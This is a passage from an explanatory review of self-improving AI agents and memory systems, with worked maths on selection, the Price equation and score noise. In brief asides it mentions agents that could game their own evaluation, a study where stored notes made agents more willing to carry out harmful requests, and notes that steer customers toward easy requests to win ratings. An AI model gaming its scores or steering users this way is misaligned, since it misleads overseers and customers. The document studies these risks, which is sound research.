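|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The SWE-bench search had no access to Polyglot, so leaked tests can't explain that agent's gain on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, possibly because Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a solution in a single file and so give less practice at changing a large codebase. In another test, an agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

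Zhang and colleagues ran all of this in isolated environments with time limits. They also made a preliminary attempt to use the search to reduce hallucination.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. This doesn't carry over to most other tasks, since getting better at writing poetry, for instance, doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code. The system also depends on a handwritten diagnosis prompt that no agent can change.

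Hyperagents, first released in March 2026 and revised in November, addresses both problems. Each agent in the archive is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program and can also edit itself. At the start, the task agent makes a single model call. The meta agent has a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left.

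Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The more informative experiments covered two other kinds of work in the same run. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, it had to write a reward function, which a training program then used to teach a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its torso as high as possible.

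These are the median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each:

| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates the improvement in judgment, because the starting agent scored zero for not putting its answers in the required format. One evolved version accepted 99% of papers and was 49% accurate, so an agent could score about half by using the right format and always giving the same answer. A handwritten reviewer from earlier work scored 0.630, within the confidence interval for Hyperagents of 0.590 to 0.750.

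In the robotics task, a reward function that rewards only torso height scores 0.348, because the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. Hyperagents almost always produced reward functions that made the robot jump, which works better but requires it to crouch first. The customized Darwin Gödel Machine often got stuck on reward functions that made the robot stand.

Even so, the difference between Hyperagents and the customized system was not statistically significant on either task. The experiment therefore shows that an editable meta agent can do about as well without human help as a system that people have adapted to the task, but not that it does better.

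### Testing the ability to improve

A high task score doesn't reveal whether the meta agent has become any better at its job. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues freeze a meta agent, let it produce up to k new task agents, and calculate

imp@k = (score of the best new task agent) − (score of the starting task agent).

They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and tested them in a new domain, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. From each earlier run, they chose the agent whose descendants had improved on it most on average, weighting each generation 0.6 times as much as the one before. They used this measure only to pick agents for the transfer test, not in the search that produced them.

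With k set to 50, the median improvement was 0.0 for the original meta agent and 0.630 for the evolved agents. Nearly all of this benefit came from the evolved meta agent, the code that makes improvements. Transferring it alone gave 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine showed no improvement.

That is good evidence of a transferable skill, but the skill may be fairly basic. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so much of the difference could come from evolved meta agents being better at noticing and fixing this kind of failure. The transfer clearly saved time, but it may not have raised the final score. Its advantage shrank in longer runs where the meta agents could keep changing, and after 200 rounds the transferred agents' score of 0.640 was not statistically significantly different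 from the 0.610 reached by agents starting from scratch.

### Notes and tools for later versions

Some of the changes Hyperagents made to itself had no direct use in the tasks. The starting program had no long-term memory, but a meta agent, without being asked, wrote a tool for saving timestamped notes to a file. It also wrote a tracker that recorded each generation's score and compared the average of the latest five with that of the previous five.

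The notes include analysis as well as numbers. According to one entry, generation 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer, at 63%, but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was more balanced at 61%. The entry includes a suggestion to combine the two. According to another, generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52% because the previous generation had overcorrected. Later meta agents read these notes before making their edits. Some versions also adjusted their plans to the number of rounds left, making large changes early and cautious ones near the end.

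This file helps when a descendant uses it to make a better edit, not when the agent reviews a paper. However, the rule for choosing parents depends only on an agent's own score and its number of children, so an agent gets no credit for notes that help its descendants. The file can still spread as Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts do. Descendants inherit it, and if it helps produce high-scoring agents, the search will favor agents that carry it.

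Keeping notes and tracking results are common programming practices, so the model may have added them simply because they seemed useful, without any selection for their later effects. Zhang and colleagues describe these features as emerging from the pursuit of better task performance, but their examples from the logs don't show whether that or the simpler explanation is correct.

### What the agents could not change

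In the main experiments, Hyperagents could edit the meta agent but not the tasks, the scoring program, the underlying model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation.

A side experiment did let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. Within a few rounds, agents in every run had reinvented a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The final score, averaged over paper review and robotics, was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for purely random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

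Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be responsible. They don't claim to have shown self-improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

### Do earlier designs help?

Experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents suggest that an archive is valuable, but El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) found in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* that it can also hinder the search. They ran three versions of a search modelled on Meta Agent Search. In the first, the meta agent was given every earlier design, as in the original. In the second, it was given only the seven initial handwritten designs, so it couldn't learn from its own. In the third, it was given the seven best designs so far.

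| Test score | Best handwritten design | Sees all designs | Sees only handwritten designs | Sees seven best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Math (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta agent did worse when it saw all its earlier designs than when it ignored them. Showing it only the best ones removed this disadvantage, but on average the agent did no better than when it ignored them all. The averages come from three runs, and the math scores varied a lot between runs, so the small differences in the table mean little.

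These results are compatible with the benefit of an archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine. That system uses its archive to choose which agent to edit next, and the editing agent then works from one parent's code and logs. Meta Agent Search gives the model the whole archive to read. An archive can be a good source of starting points even if reading all of it doesn't help the model.

### Cost and extra attempts

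El and colleagues also calculated when a search pays for itself. If the search costs C₀ and the resulting agent costs C per question, answering n questions costs

C₀ + nC.

The agents that the search designed usually cost more per question than the handwritten ones, so they had to answer enough additional questions correctly to make up for both that difference and the cost of the search. On DROP and MMLU, their cost per correct answer fell below that of the handwritten agent after about 15,000 questions. On the other two datasets, it stayed higher regardless of the number of questions. These figures apply to question answering with one kind of meta agent, but searches over coding agents also take a lot of time and computation. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. A 100-round run of Hyperagents on paper review and robotics used roughly 84 million tokens, including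 33 million for editing.

Scores are also harder to compare because the evolved agents use more computing per question. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine makes several attempts at a task and picks one, and the original agent might also do better if it could try several times. A fair test would give both agents the same amount of computing per task. Zhang and colleagues note that evolved agents can use more model calls, and they leave a comparison with equal computing to future work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution* (2026) reports that searches over scaffolds can fail to beat simple methods that use more computing on each task, and can severely overfit. Zhou (2026) cites this paper as a challenge for the field in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*.

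Zhou's own experiments partly control for this. A frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, rewrote its own scaffold for a set of text-based games. Its reasoning mode was on while it edited but off while it played, so longer reasoning during play couldn't explain the gains. On four moderately difficult games, the gains in progress ranged from 15.0 percentage points (MiniHack) to 39.3 (BabyAI). Progress did not improve on NLE, a much harder environment based on the dungeon game NetHack.

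Zhou attributes the failure on NLE to two limits. First, a search needs scores that distinguish better versions from worse ones, so it has little to select from if every version fails at almost everything. Second, a new scaffold can't make up for abilities that the frozen model lacks. Hu and colleagues gave this second explanation for the small gains on science questions.

### Learning from comparisons

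In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier systems waste much of the information in their archives. Those systems use the archive to rank agents and choose the next parent, but they base each edit on a single run, usually a failed one. The new system can show an agent its runs on two different tasks, so that it can look for a common weakness. It can also show the agent how a member of another lineage handled the same task. The archive already holds these records, so the comparisons require no additional tests.

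A simplified model explains why this might help. Suppose an agent has L components, d of them are faulty, and each task depends on k components chosen at random. The agent solves a task only if all k work, which happens with a probability of approximately

((L − d)/L)ᵏ.

With 20 components, four faults and three components per task, the chance that a task uses no faulty component is 0.8³, or about 51%. A single failure shows only that at least one of the task's three components is faulty. If a second task fails for the same reason, the fault must be among the components that both tasks use. There are usually fewer of these, so an edit to one of them is more likely to fix a real fault. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing failures gives an advantage in this model, provided that the evidence is sound. Comparing two failures with unrelated causes could mislead the agent.

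On Polyglot, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. The researchers also report consistent gains over the earlier methods they compared it with, on both Polyglot and SWE-bench. This partly answers the doubts about archives, since a few well-chosen records seem to help even though a prompt full of old designs did not. The evolved scaffold also worked with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scoring 96.9%. But a stronger model might also do well on Polyglot in a plain scaffold, so it's unclear from the score alone how much the scaffold contributed.

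## Keeping notes that later prove useful

The searches described so far test a whole prompt or program and then decide whether to keep it. An agent's memory can change in smaller steps, because after any session the agent can add one note, reword another or delete a third. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe how such a memory affects a frozen model. In slightly simplified notation,

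y = π(x, M(x)),

where x is a new task, M(x) is the set of notes the agent retrieves for it, π is the frozen model and y is the output. Since π never changes, the agent can improve only through which notes exist and which ones it retrieves.

Memory can change in three ways. In the retailer's case, they would look like this:

- Writing: at the end of a conversation, the model notes down whatever it thinks will be useful later.
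- Reflection: after a poor rating, a model reads the transcript, works out what went wrong and adds or revises a note.
- Selection by results: the software records how later conversations go when a note is in use, and keeps, ranks or deletes the note based on that record.

Strictly speaking, only selection by results chooses notes by later performance. With writing and reflection, a model predicts that a note will help, and the note can stay in memory even if it doesn't. Many systems combine these methods, because a model has to write the notes before a rule can rank them.

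### Storing what worked once

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that writes its own memory. The agent plays the video game Minecraft using GPT-4, whose weights are frozen. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a program to carry it out. The game runs the program and returns progress messages and errors, which GPT-4 uses to revise the program for up to four rounds. Another instance of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. If it has, the agent saves the program in a skill library. On later tasks, the agent retrieves the five saved programs whose descriptions fit best and can use them to build new programs.

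The library helped when the researchers moved the agent to a new world and gave it unfamiliar tasks. Making a golden sword took 18 rounds of prompting on average with the library and 30 without it. For a compass, the figures were 18 and 26. Each average comes from only three attempts.

A program must pass the critic's check once to enter the library. Its results on later tasks don't affect whether it stays or how often the agent retrieves it, so a program that worked only because the agent was next to the right materials stays in the library even if it fails elsewhere.

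### Learning from failed attempts

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes notes about its mistakes. After a failed attempt, a model reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent reads this account before trying the task again.

Reflexion tested its agent on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. The agent reflected and started over if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of the tasks within 12 trials. An agent that started over without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven trials. The written explanation seems to help in addition to the record of the failure. On HotpotQA questions, reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points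 more than showing the model its previous attempt.

Reflexion usually keeps only the latest one to three reflections so that they fit in the model's input. It drops the oldest first, so a worse reflection can replace a useful one. The experiments also don't show whether a reflection on one task would help with another, because the agent used its reflections to retry the task that had produced them.

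### A playbook with counters

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses reflection to build up lessons that carry over between tasks. The system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of short entries, such as strategies and common mistakes. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often the model has marked it as helpful or harmful.

ACE uses a language model in three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which playbook entries were useful or misleading. The Reflector reads the attempt and any feedback and draws lessons from them. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

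Adding entries one at a time prevents a failure the researchers call context collapse. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrites its whole memory at every step. At step 60 of one run, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without such a memory.

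On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email and payments, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. GEPA reached 46.4% with the same model. ACE still scored 57.2% when the Reflector had no access to the correct solutions, because whether the agent's code ran or failed still provided feedback.

ACE did worse when it had neither correct answers nor feedback of this kind. On a task that involved labeling terms in financial documents, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE updated its playbook during the test without seeing any answers. With correct answers available during a separate training phase, ACE scored 78.3% on the same task. That score fell only to 76.1% when the researchers had the Reflector write a deliberately harmful lesson at every fifth step, but to 66.7% when it wrote one at every step.

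The counters bring ACE close to selection by results, since they build up over many tasks and the system can use them to filter out entries flagged as harmful. However, they count the model's judgments, so a "helpful" mark means that the model judged an entry to have helped, not that the agent did better with it than without it. If the model keeps misjudging an entry, the entry's counts will be wrong too.

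### Giving each note a value

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a value for each memory from the results of the tasks that used it. Each memory contains the request that led to it, a summary of what the agent did, and a number Q that estimates how useful the memory is.

For a new task, MemRL first finds up to 5 or 10 memories (depending on the benchmark) whose original requests resemble the new one. It ranks these by a score that gives equal weight to similarity and Q, and puts the top three or five in the model's input. The task then produces a reward r, and MemRL updates every memory that the model received:

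Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old).

The learning rate α controls how far one result moves the value. Suppose a note has a value of 0.50, the learning rate is 0.2, and a later task that uses the note succeeds and scores 1. The new value is

0.50 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

If the next task fails and scores 0, the value drops to 0.48. These numbers are only an illustration. In the experiments, every memory started at 0 and α was 0.3.

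This rule comes from reinforcement learning, but it changes a number stored beside the note rather than the model's weights. A note with a low value stays in memory and becomes less likely to reach the model, but it can still be retrieved if it closely matches the new request.

If the tasks and the model stay the same, the expected value of Q approaches the average reward of tasks that use the note. Q itself keeps moving, because each new result pulls it up or down. Zhang and colleagues prove that its long-run variance is at most

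α/(2 − α) × (variance of the reward).

With a learning rate of 0.2, the first factor is 1/9. If tasks using a note succeed 70% of the time, the reward's variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and Q typically differs from 0.70 by about √(0.21/9), or 0.15. So at any given moment, MemRL could easily rank this note below one with a 60% success rate. A smaller learning rate would reduce the noise but make the values respond more slowly to new rewards.

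### What the values achieved

The researchers compared MemRL with other ways of using memory, including MemP, which turns past attempts into reusable procedures. In one test, the agents worked through the same tasks ten times while their memories grew. In another, the researchers froze the memories and had the agents use them on new tasks.

| Average success rate | Tenth pass through the same tasks | New tasks |
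|---|---|---|
| No memory | 63.1% | 70.9% |
| Retrieval by similarity alone | 67.9% | 76.5% |
| MemP | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| MemRL | 77.2% | 79.4% |

The two columns cover slightly different sets of benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable. The results on new tasks are better evidence that the notes contain general lessons. MemRL beat plain similarity-based retrieval by about 3 points on new tasks, compared with 9 points on repeated tasks.

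Some of the gain on repeated tasks came from remembering answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, MemRL raised the score from 35.7% to 57.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to memorized solutions, because the questions have little in common. They gave the finished memory to a different model, Qwen3-235B, and its score rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. But they had built the memory from the entire exam, so Qwen may have been given solutions to the same questions it was tested on.

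The values predicted success. Tasks that used the lowest-valued memories succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the highest-valued. About 12% of the memories in the highest range came from failed attempts, which suggests that a record of a near miss can be worth keeping. A system like Voyager, which stores only successes, would have discarded them.

### When a useless note gets the credit

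MemRL gives the same reward to every note in the model's input, whether or not the note affected the result. Suppose the retailer's agent retrieves two notes, each with a value of 0.50. Note A explains how to find a missing parcel, and note B is an irrelevant remark about gift wrapping. The agent finds the parcel, the customer is happy, and both values rise to 0.60.

This error can last if the agent often retrieves the two notes together. Suppose the agent succeeds in 40% of conversations without A and 90% with it, while B has no effect. If A is present in 80% of the conversations that use B, B's value will tend towards

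0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

Suppose the agent also has a note C, which it always uses without other notes. Note C raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, so its value tends towards 0.70. The software therefore ranks the useless note B above the useful note C.

A note can also earn a high value because the agent retrieves it mainly for easy tasks, most of which would succeed without it. MemRL's values measure how often tasks succeed when a note is present, not how much the note adds. The strong link between value and success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since some of it may reflect how hard the tasks were.

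Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide credit among several notes, and suggest Shapley values as a possible solution. A note's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the notes. In the example with A and B, adding A raises the success rate by 0.5 whether or not B is there, so A's Shapley value is 0.5. Adding B never changes the success rate, so B's value is 0. The drawback is the number of runs required. Five notes have 32 possible combinations, and the agent would have to run several times with each one to estimate its success rate.

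Even if each note's value reflected exactly how much the note contributed to success, it would leave out any effect that the reward doesn't measure. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that notes from harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests.

### Repairing skills with poor records

In *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), results decide when to repair or replace part of the memory. The memory consists of skills, which are folders containing instructions and code. A program called a router picks a skill for each task, a judge compares the agent's answer with the correct one, and the system updates the skill's success rate:

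successes / (successes + failures).

After a failure, a model reads the record and picks the one skill that seems most responsible. If that skill's success rate is still acceptable, or the skill hasn't been used enough to tell, the model edits it. If the rate has fallen below a threshold, the system rebuilds the skill with a different approach or creates a new one. The system can also test an edited skill on a case it generates and undo the edit if the skill fails.

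Attributing a failure to one skill avoids blaming everything the agent used. But the choice of skill depends on a model's judgment, as ACE's counters do, and a wrong choice could lead the system to edit a skill that worked.

The researchers tested the system with Gemini-3.1-Flash as the frozen model. They compared it with a version that still retrieved skills and collected feedback but never repaired or created any skills. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and tools, the full system scored 66.0% and the reduced one 52.3%. The test had only 65 questions, so the difference is about nine questions. On 342 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the scores were 38.7% and 17.9%.

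The library grew from 5 skills to 41 on GAIA and to 235 on the exam. Most of the skills that the agent improved while training on GAIA went unused in its test, because the questions were too varied. The exam's test questions came from the same subjects as its training questions, so the agent could reuse a biology skill on new biology questions. The language model stayed frozen, but the researchers trained the router, so the system doesn't rely on stored text alone.

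### Searching for better ways to take notes

A search can also vary the instructions for taking notes. *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) starts with four basic instructions, for inserting, updating, deleting and skipping information. A small neural network, the controller, chooses instructions suited to each part of a conversation, and a frozen language model follows them to write the notes. After the conversation, the system tests whether the notes help the model answer questions about it.

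These scores train the controller, so MemSkill changes some weights, but not the language model's. Every 100 training steps, another frozen model examines the questions with the worst results, identifies what the notes were missing, and makes up to three changes to the instructions. The system saves the best-performing set of instructions and restores it if a change makes performance worse.

The instructions that emerged depended on the task. Those for long conversations included recording when events happened and who took part, while those for the household chores in ALFWorld included tracking each object's location and state.

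On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, MemSkill scored 53.8, compared with 49.7 for the best earlier system in the main comparison. With only the original four instructions, it scored 46.5. When the search could refine those four but not add new ones, it scored 47.5, so most of the benefit depended on new instructions. The full set also worked with a second language model that was not used in the search, scoring 54.1, compared with 36.2 for the original four.

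Restoring an earlier set of instructions selects by results, but it keeps or discards the set as a whole. If three changes together raise the score, all three survive, even if one of them is useless. Similarly, the notes file that Hyperagents created for itself survives along with the agent that carries it. Ren and colleagues trace the idea of undoing unhelpful changes to Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s, which reversed a program's changes to itself unless they led to lasting increases in reward.

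*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) applies the same approach to playbooks like ACE's, treating ACE's cycle of generating, reflecting and curating as one procedure among many and searching for better ones. It reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, which suggests that no single style of note-taking suits every task. *SkillOS* (2026) instead treats choosing what to store as something to learn over a long horizon, and criticizes earlier training methods for relying mostly on short series of tasks.

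### Memory in current products

Two Anthropic products change an agent's memory between sessions. Claude Code does this by writing notes for itself, while the "dreaming" process added to Claude Managed Agents in 2026 is closer to reflection.

Anthropic's descriptions of these features don't mention using later results to decide which notes to keep. A developer who approves dreaming's changes is judging whether the notes will help, not measuring results. Anthropic hasn't said whether it compares how sessions go with and without a given note, so neither product can be counted as an example of selection by results.

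A practical obstacle may be the lack of a reliable score. Memento-Skills is available as installable software, but its published method relies on a judge with access to the correct answer. Everyday requests rarely come with a correct answer, so a product that ranked its notes by results would need some other signal, such as passing software tests or customer ratings like the retailer's. It would then favor the notes that raised that signal.

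## Selection as optimization without gradients

Ranking an agent's notes by customer ratings changes which notes the agent ends up with, even though the ranking rule writes nothing and computes no gradient. The rule puts the stored text under optimization pressure. This pressure exists whenever the text varies, later versions copy the variations, and higher-scoring variants leave more copies. Biologists give much the same conditions for evolution by natural selection.

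The retailer's monthly routine meets all of these conditions, and removing any one of them would end the selection pressure. If every notes file had the same line about refunds, comparing the files couldn't select for or against that line. If an employee wrote each replacement file from scratch, the winner's lines wouldn't carry over. If the software dropped a file at random, the ratings wouldn't affect what survived.

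### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who later turned to evolutionary theory, derived an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. He meant it to cover "selection in general" as well as genes. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is a number that describes a trait of a variant, and Δz̄ is the change in its average over one round. The number w is how many copies a variant leaves, divided by the average for all variants. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and Gardner defines this term as selection. He calls the second term transmission, and it covers whatever changes during copying. In that term, Δz is the difference in z between a variant and its copies, and E is the average over all variants.

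Suppose the retailer has four notes. Two of them steer customers toward easy requests, which tend to earn good ratings, so the software copies those two more often:

| Note | Steers customers (z) | Relative number of copies (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 |

The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their separate averages:

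Cov(w, z) = (0 + 0 + 1.2 + 1.2)/4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1.

If the copies are exact, the second term is zero and the average trait rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Fractional copy counts are averages, so 20 notes of each kind would become 16 that don't steer customers and 24 that do. Nobody at the retailer chose this increase, and the software doesn't record the trait.

Gardner also writes the covariance as a slope times a variance. In the example, steering customers raises w by 0.4 and the variance of z is 0.25, so the covariance is again 0.1. Selection therefore weakens as the notes become more alike. If 90% of them already steered customers, the variance would be 0.09, and the same slope would raise the average by less than 0.04.

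A proposer's edits belong in the transmission term. If a model edits the new copies and removes the steering line from a quarter of those that have it, the transmission term is −0.15. This outweighs the 0.1 from selection, and the average falls to 0.45. Removing the line from one in six of those copies would cancel the effect of selection.

The covariance doesn't have to reflect a cause, so a useless remark that happened to be in notes 3 and 4 would spread just as fast.

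Some biologists consider the Price equation empty. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) discusses critics who compare it to a footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is a mathematical identity, but values it for separating selection from every other source of change. Gardner similarly argues that it defines selection without predicting what will happen. The equation therefore can't show in advance that a search will favor notes that steer customers, and finding out requires measuring how many copies those notes leave.

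It also covers only one round without further assumptions. If steering notes always left 1.5 times as many copies as other notes, their share would rise from 50% to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 98% after ten. But the ratio might change as customers got used to the agent or the notes changed in other ways.

### How selection resembles gradient descent

Selection over text computes no gradient, but its average effect can have the same form as a gradient step. Let p be the share of notes that steer customers. With the numbers above, the average number of copies per note is

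0.8(1 − p) + 1.2p,

which has a slope of 0.4. Selection moved p in the direction of this slope, by 0.4 times the variance p(1 − p). The variance acted as the step size.

This is a simple case of replicator dynamics, which describe populations of exact copies. As *The Price Equation Program* explains, the covariance then accounts for the whole change in the average. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to many traits at once and to most common learning algorithms. In his notation,

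Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ,

where θ̄ is a list of average trait values, f describes how performance changes with each trait, and M rescales the step. The remaining terms are b, which includes effects like momentum, and random noise ξ.

In selection, M is the covariance matrix of the variants' traits, and f contains the slopes from regressing fitness on those traits. In plain gradient descent, M is a fixed step size and f is the gradient. Frank shows that the regression slopes approach the gradient as the variants become more alike.

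Evolution strategies lie between these two cases. They improve a list of numbers by testing variations on it. One popular version, CMA-ES, draws random variations around the current list, ranks them by test results, and moves the list toward a weighted average of the best. It needs no derivatives, yet Frank shows that the list's movement is approximately Mf. CMA-ES is also designed to keep its variations spread out, whereas natural selection uses up variation fastest in the direction where selection is strongest, then slows until mutation restores some. An archive of varied agents may help a search over code avoid the same slowdown.

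The comparison is looser for stored text. Frank's limit requires variants that differ only slightly, but changing one word in a prompt can change an agent's behavior completely. A gradient also gives a direction of change for each weight, while a search may get only one number per variant. Traits that raise the score still tend to become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them. This can happen even when the model is frozen, because selection acts on the stored text.

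### Measuring selection in bits

*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) describes natural selection as an algorithm for accumulating information. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure optimization in bits, the usual unit of information. Let p be the probability that a random outcome would be at least as good as the one achieved. The optimization is then

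log₂(1/p).

Reaching the top quarter of outcomes takes 2 bits of optimization. Picking the best of 80 independent candidates provides at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits, and doubling the number of candidates to 160 raises that maximum by only one bit.

The winner must be one of the 80 candidates, so the chance that a given text wins is at most 80 times the chance that it appears in a single proposal. If a proposer writes a certain harmful line once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 80 can raise the chance that the winner contains that line to at most 80 in a million.

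The average shift is smaller. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied language models that produce n independent answers and return the one with the highest score. They measured how far this shifts the distribution of answers using Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the selected answers have become. They proved that it is at most

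ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For 80 answers this is about 3.4 nats, or 4.9 bits. The true value can be much lower, although earlier papers treated the formula as exact. If a model has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, selection can shift the distribution by at most one bit, however many times the model answers. Similarly, a search has little to select from if its proposer keeps suggesting the same two ideas.

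Selecting for every desired trait in one round quickly requires too many candidates as the number of traits grows. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* argues that testing for job applicants who already have every needed skill scales poorly, and that the alternative is to train people. Suppose a good notes file needs ten particular lines, and each has an independent 50% chance of appearing in a candidate. On average, only one candidate in 1,024 will have all ten. A search that copies its winners can add the lines one at a time. If each round tests the current file with and without the next line, ten rounds and 20 tests are enough.

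The limits for separate rounds add up, so testing 80 candidates in 20 rounds of four could supply up to 40 bits, compared with 6.3 for testing them all at once. However, the search can build up lines this way only if each line raises the score by a detectable amount on its own.

The 6.3 bits also don't limit what the Darwin Gödel Machine could achieve with its 80 new agents, since each one builds on a parent that has read its own logs. Suppose a proposer writes the right fix once in 1,000 attempts without seeing the error message, and half the time after seeing it. Reading the message makes the right fix 500 times as likely, a gain of about 9 bits before any scoring.

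Any count of bits therefore depends on what would have happened by default. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes this default distribution in its definitions, and one reader argues in a comment that finding the right default is basically the whole problem. The count also doesn't reflect how much better the winner is. The best of 80 notes files gets the same 6.3 bits whether it leads by a full star or a hundredth of a star.

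### How noise misleads a search

A score based on a limited number of tasks is partly luck. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on 60 independent tasks has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/60) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 percentage points. Now suppose a search tests 80 agents that are all exactly this good. The highest of 80 normally distributed values is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent will score about 16 points too high. It will appear to solve 66% of tasks, and the search will keep it even though it is no better than the others.

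In a real search some agents are better than others, but luck still inflates the winner's score. If the agents' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would score about 20 points above average, but its true success rate would be only about 7 points above average. An agent's child inherits its code but not the luck that raised its score. *The Price Equation Program* makes a similar distinction between the inherited part of fitness and environmental effects that offspring don't receive.

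Retesting the winner on new tasks corrects the error. Its luck on the first 60 tasks doesn't affect the new ones, so its expected score there is its true rate of 50%. This works only if the search doesn't use the new scores to choose a winner again, since that would favor agents that were lucky the second time.

Combining old and new tasks corrects only part of the error. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores on 200 tasks include results from the 60 tasks used to decide which agents to test further. In the example, the winner would average 66% on those 60 and 50% on the other 140, for a combined score of about 55%. Reporting the score on the 140 new tasks separately would remove the remaining 5-point overestimate.

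Luck can't explain the system's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. If all 80 agents had a true success rate of 20%, the best would score about 33% on the first 60 tasks and 24% on the full 200. Single steps are less certain, because the difference between a parent's score and its child's on 60 tasks has a standard error of up to about 9 points. So the two drops in the final agent's ancestry could be partly bad luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are noisy, and they chose the 40% threshold for further testing based on the noise in early runs.

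These calculations probably overstate the noise, because all the agents attempt the same tasks. Suppose every agent always solves 20 of the 60 tasks, always fails another 20, and has an even chance on the rest. The standard error is then 3.7 points, and the best of 80 will score about 9 points too high. But reusing the same tasks creates a different error, because the search may favor agents that happen to suit those tasks.

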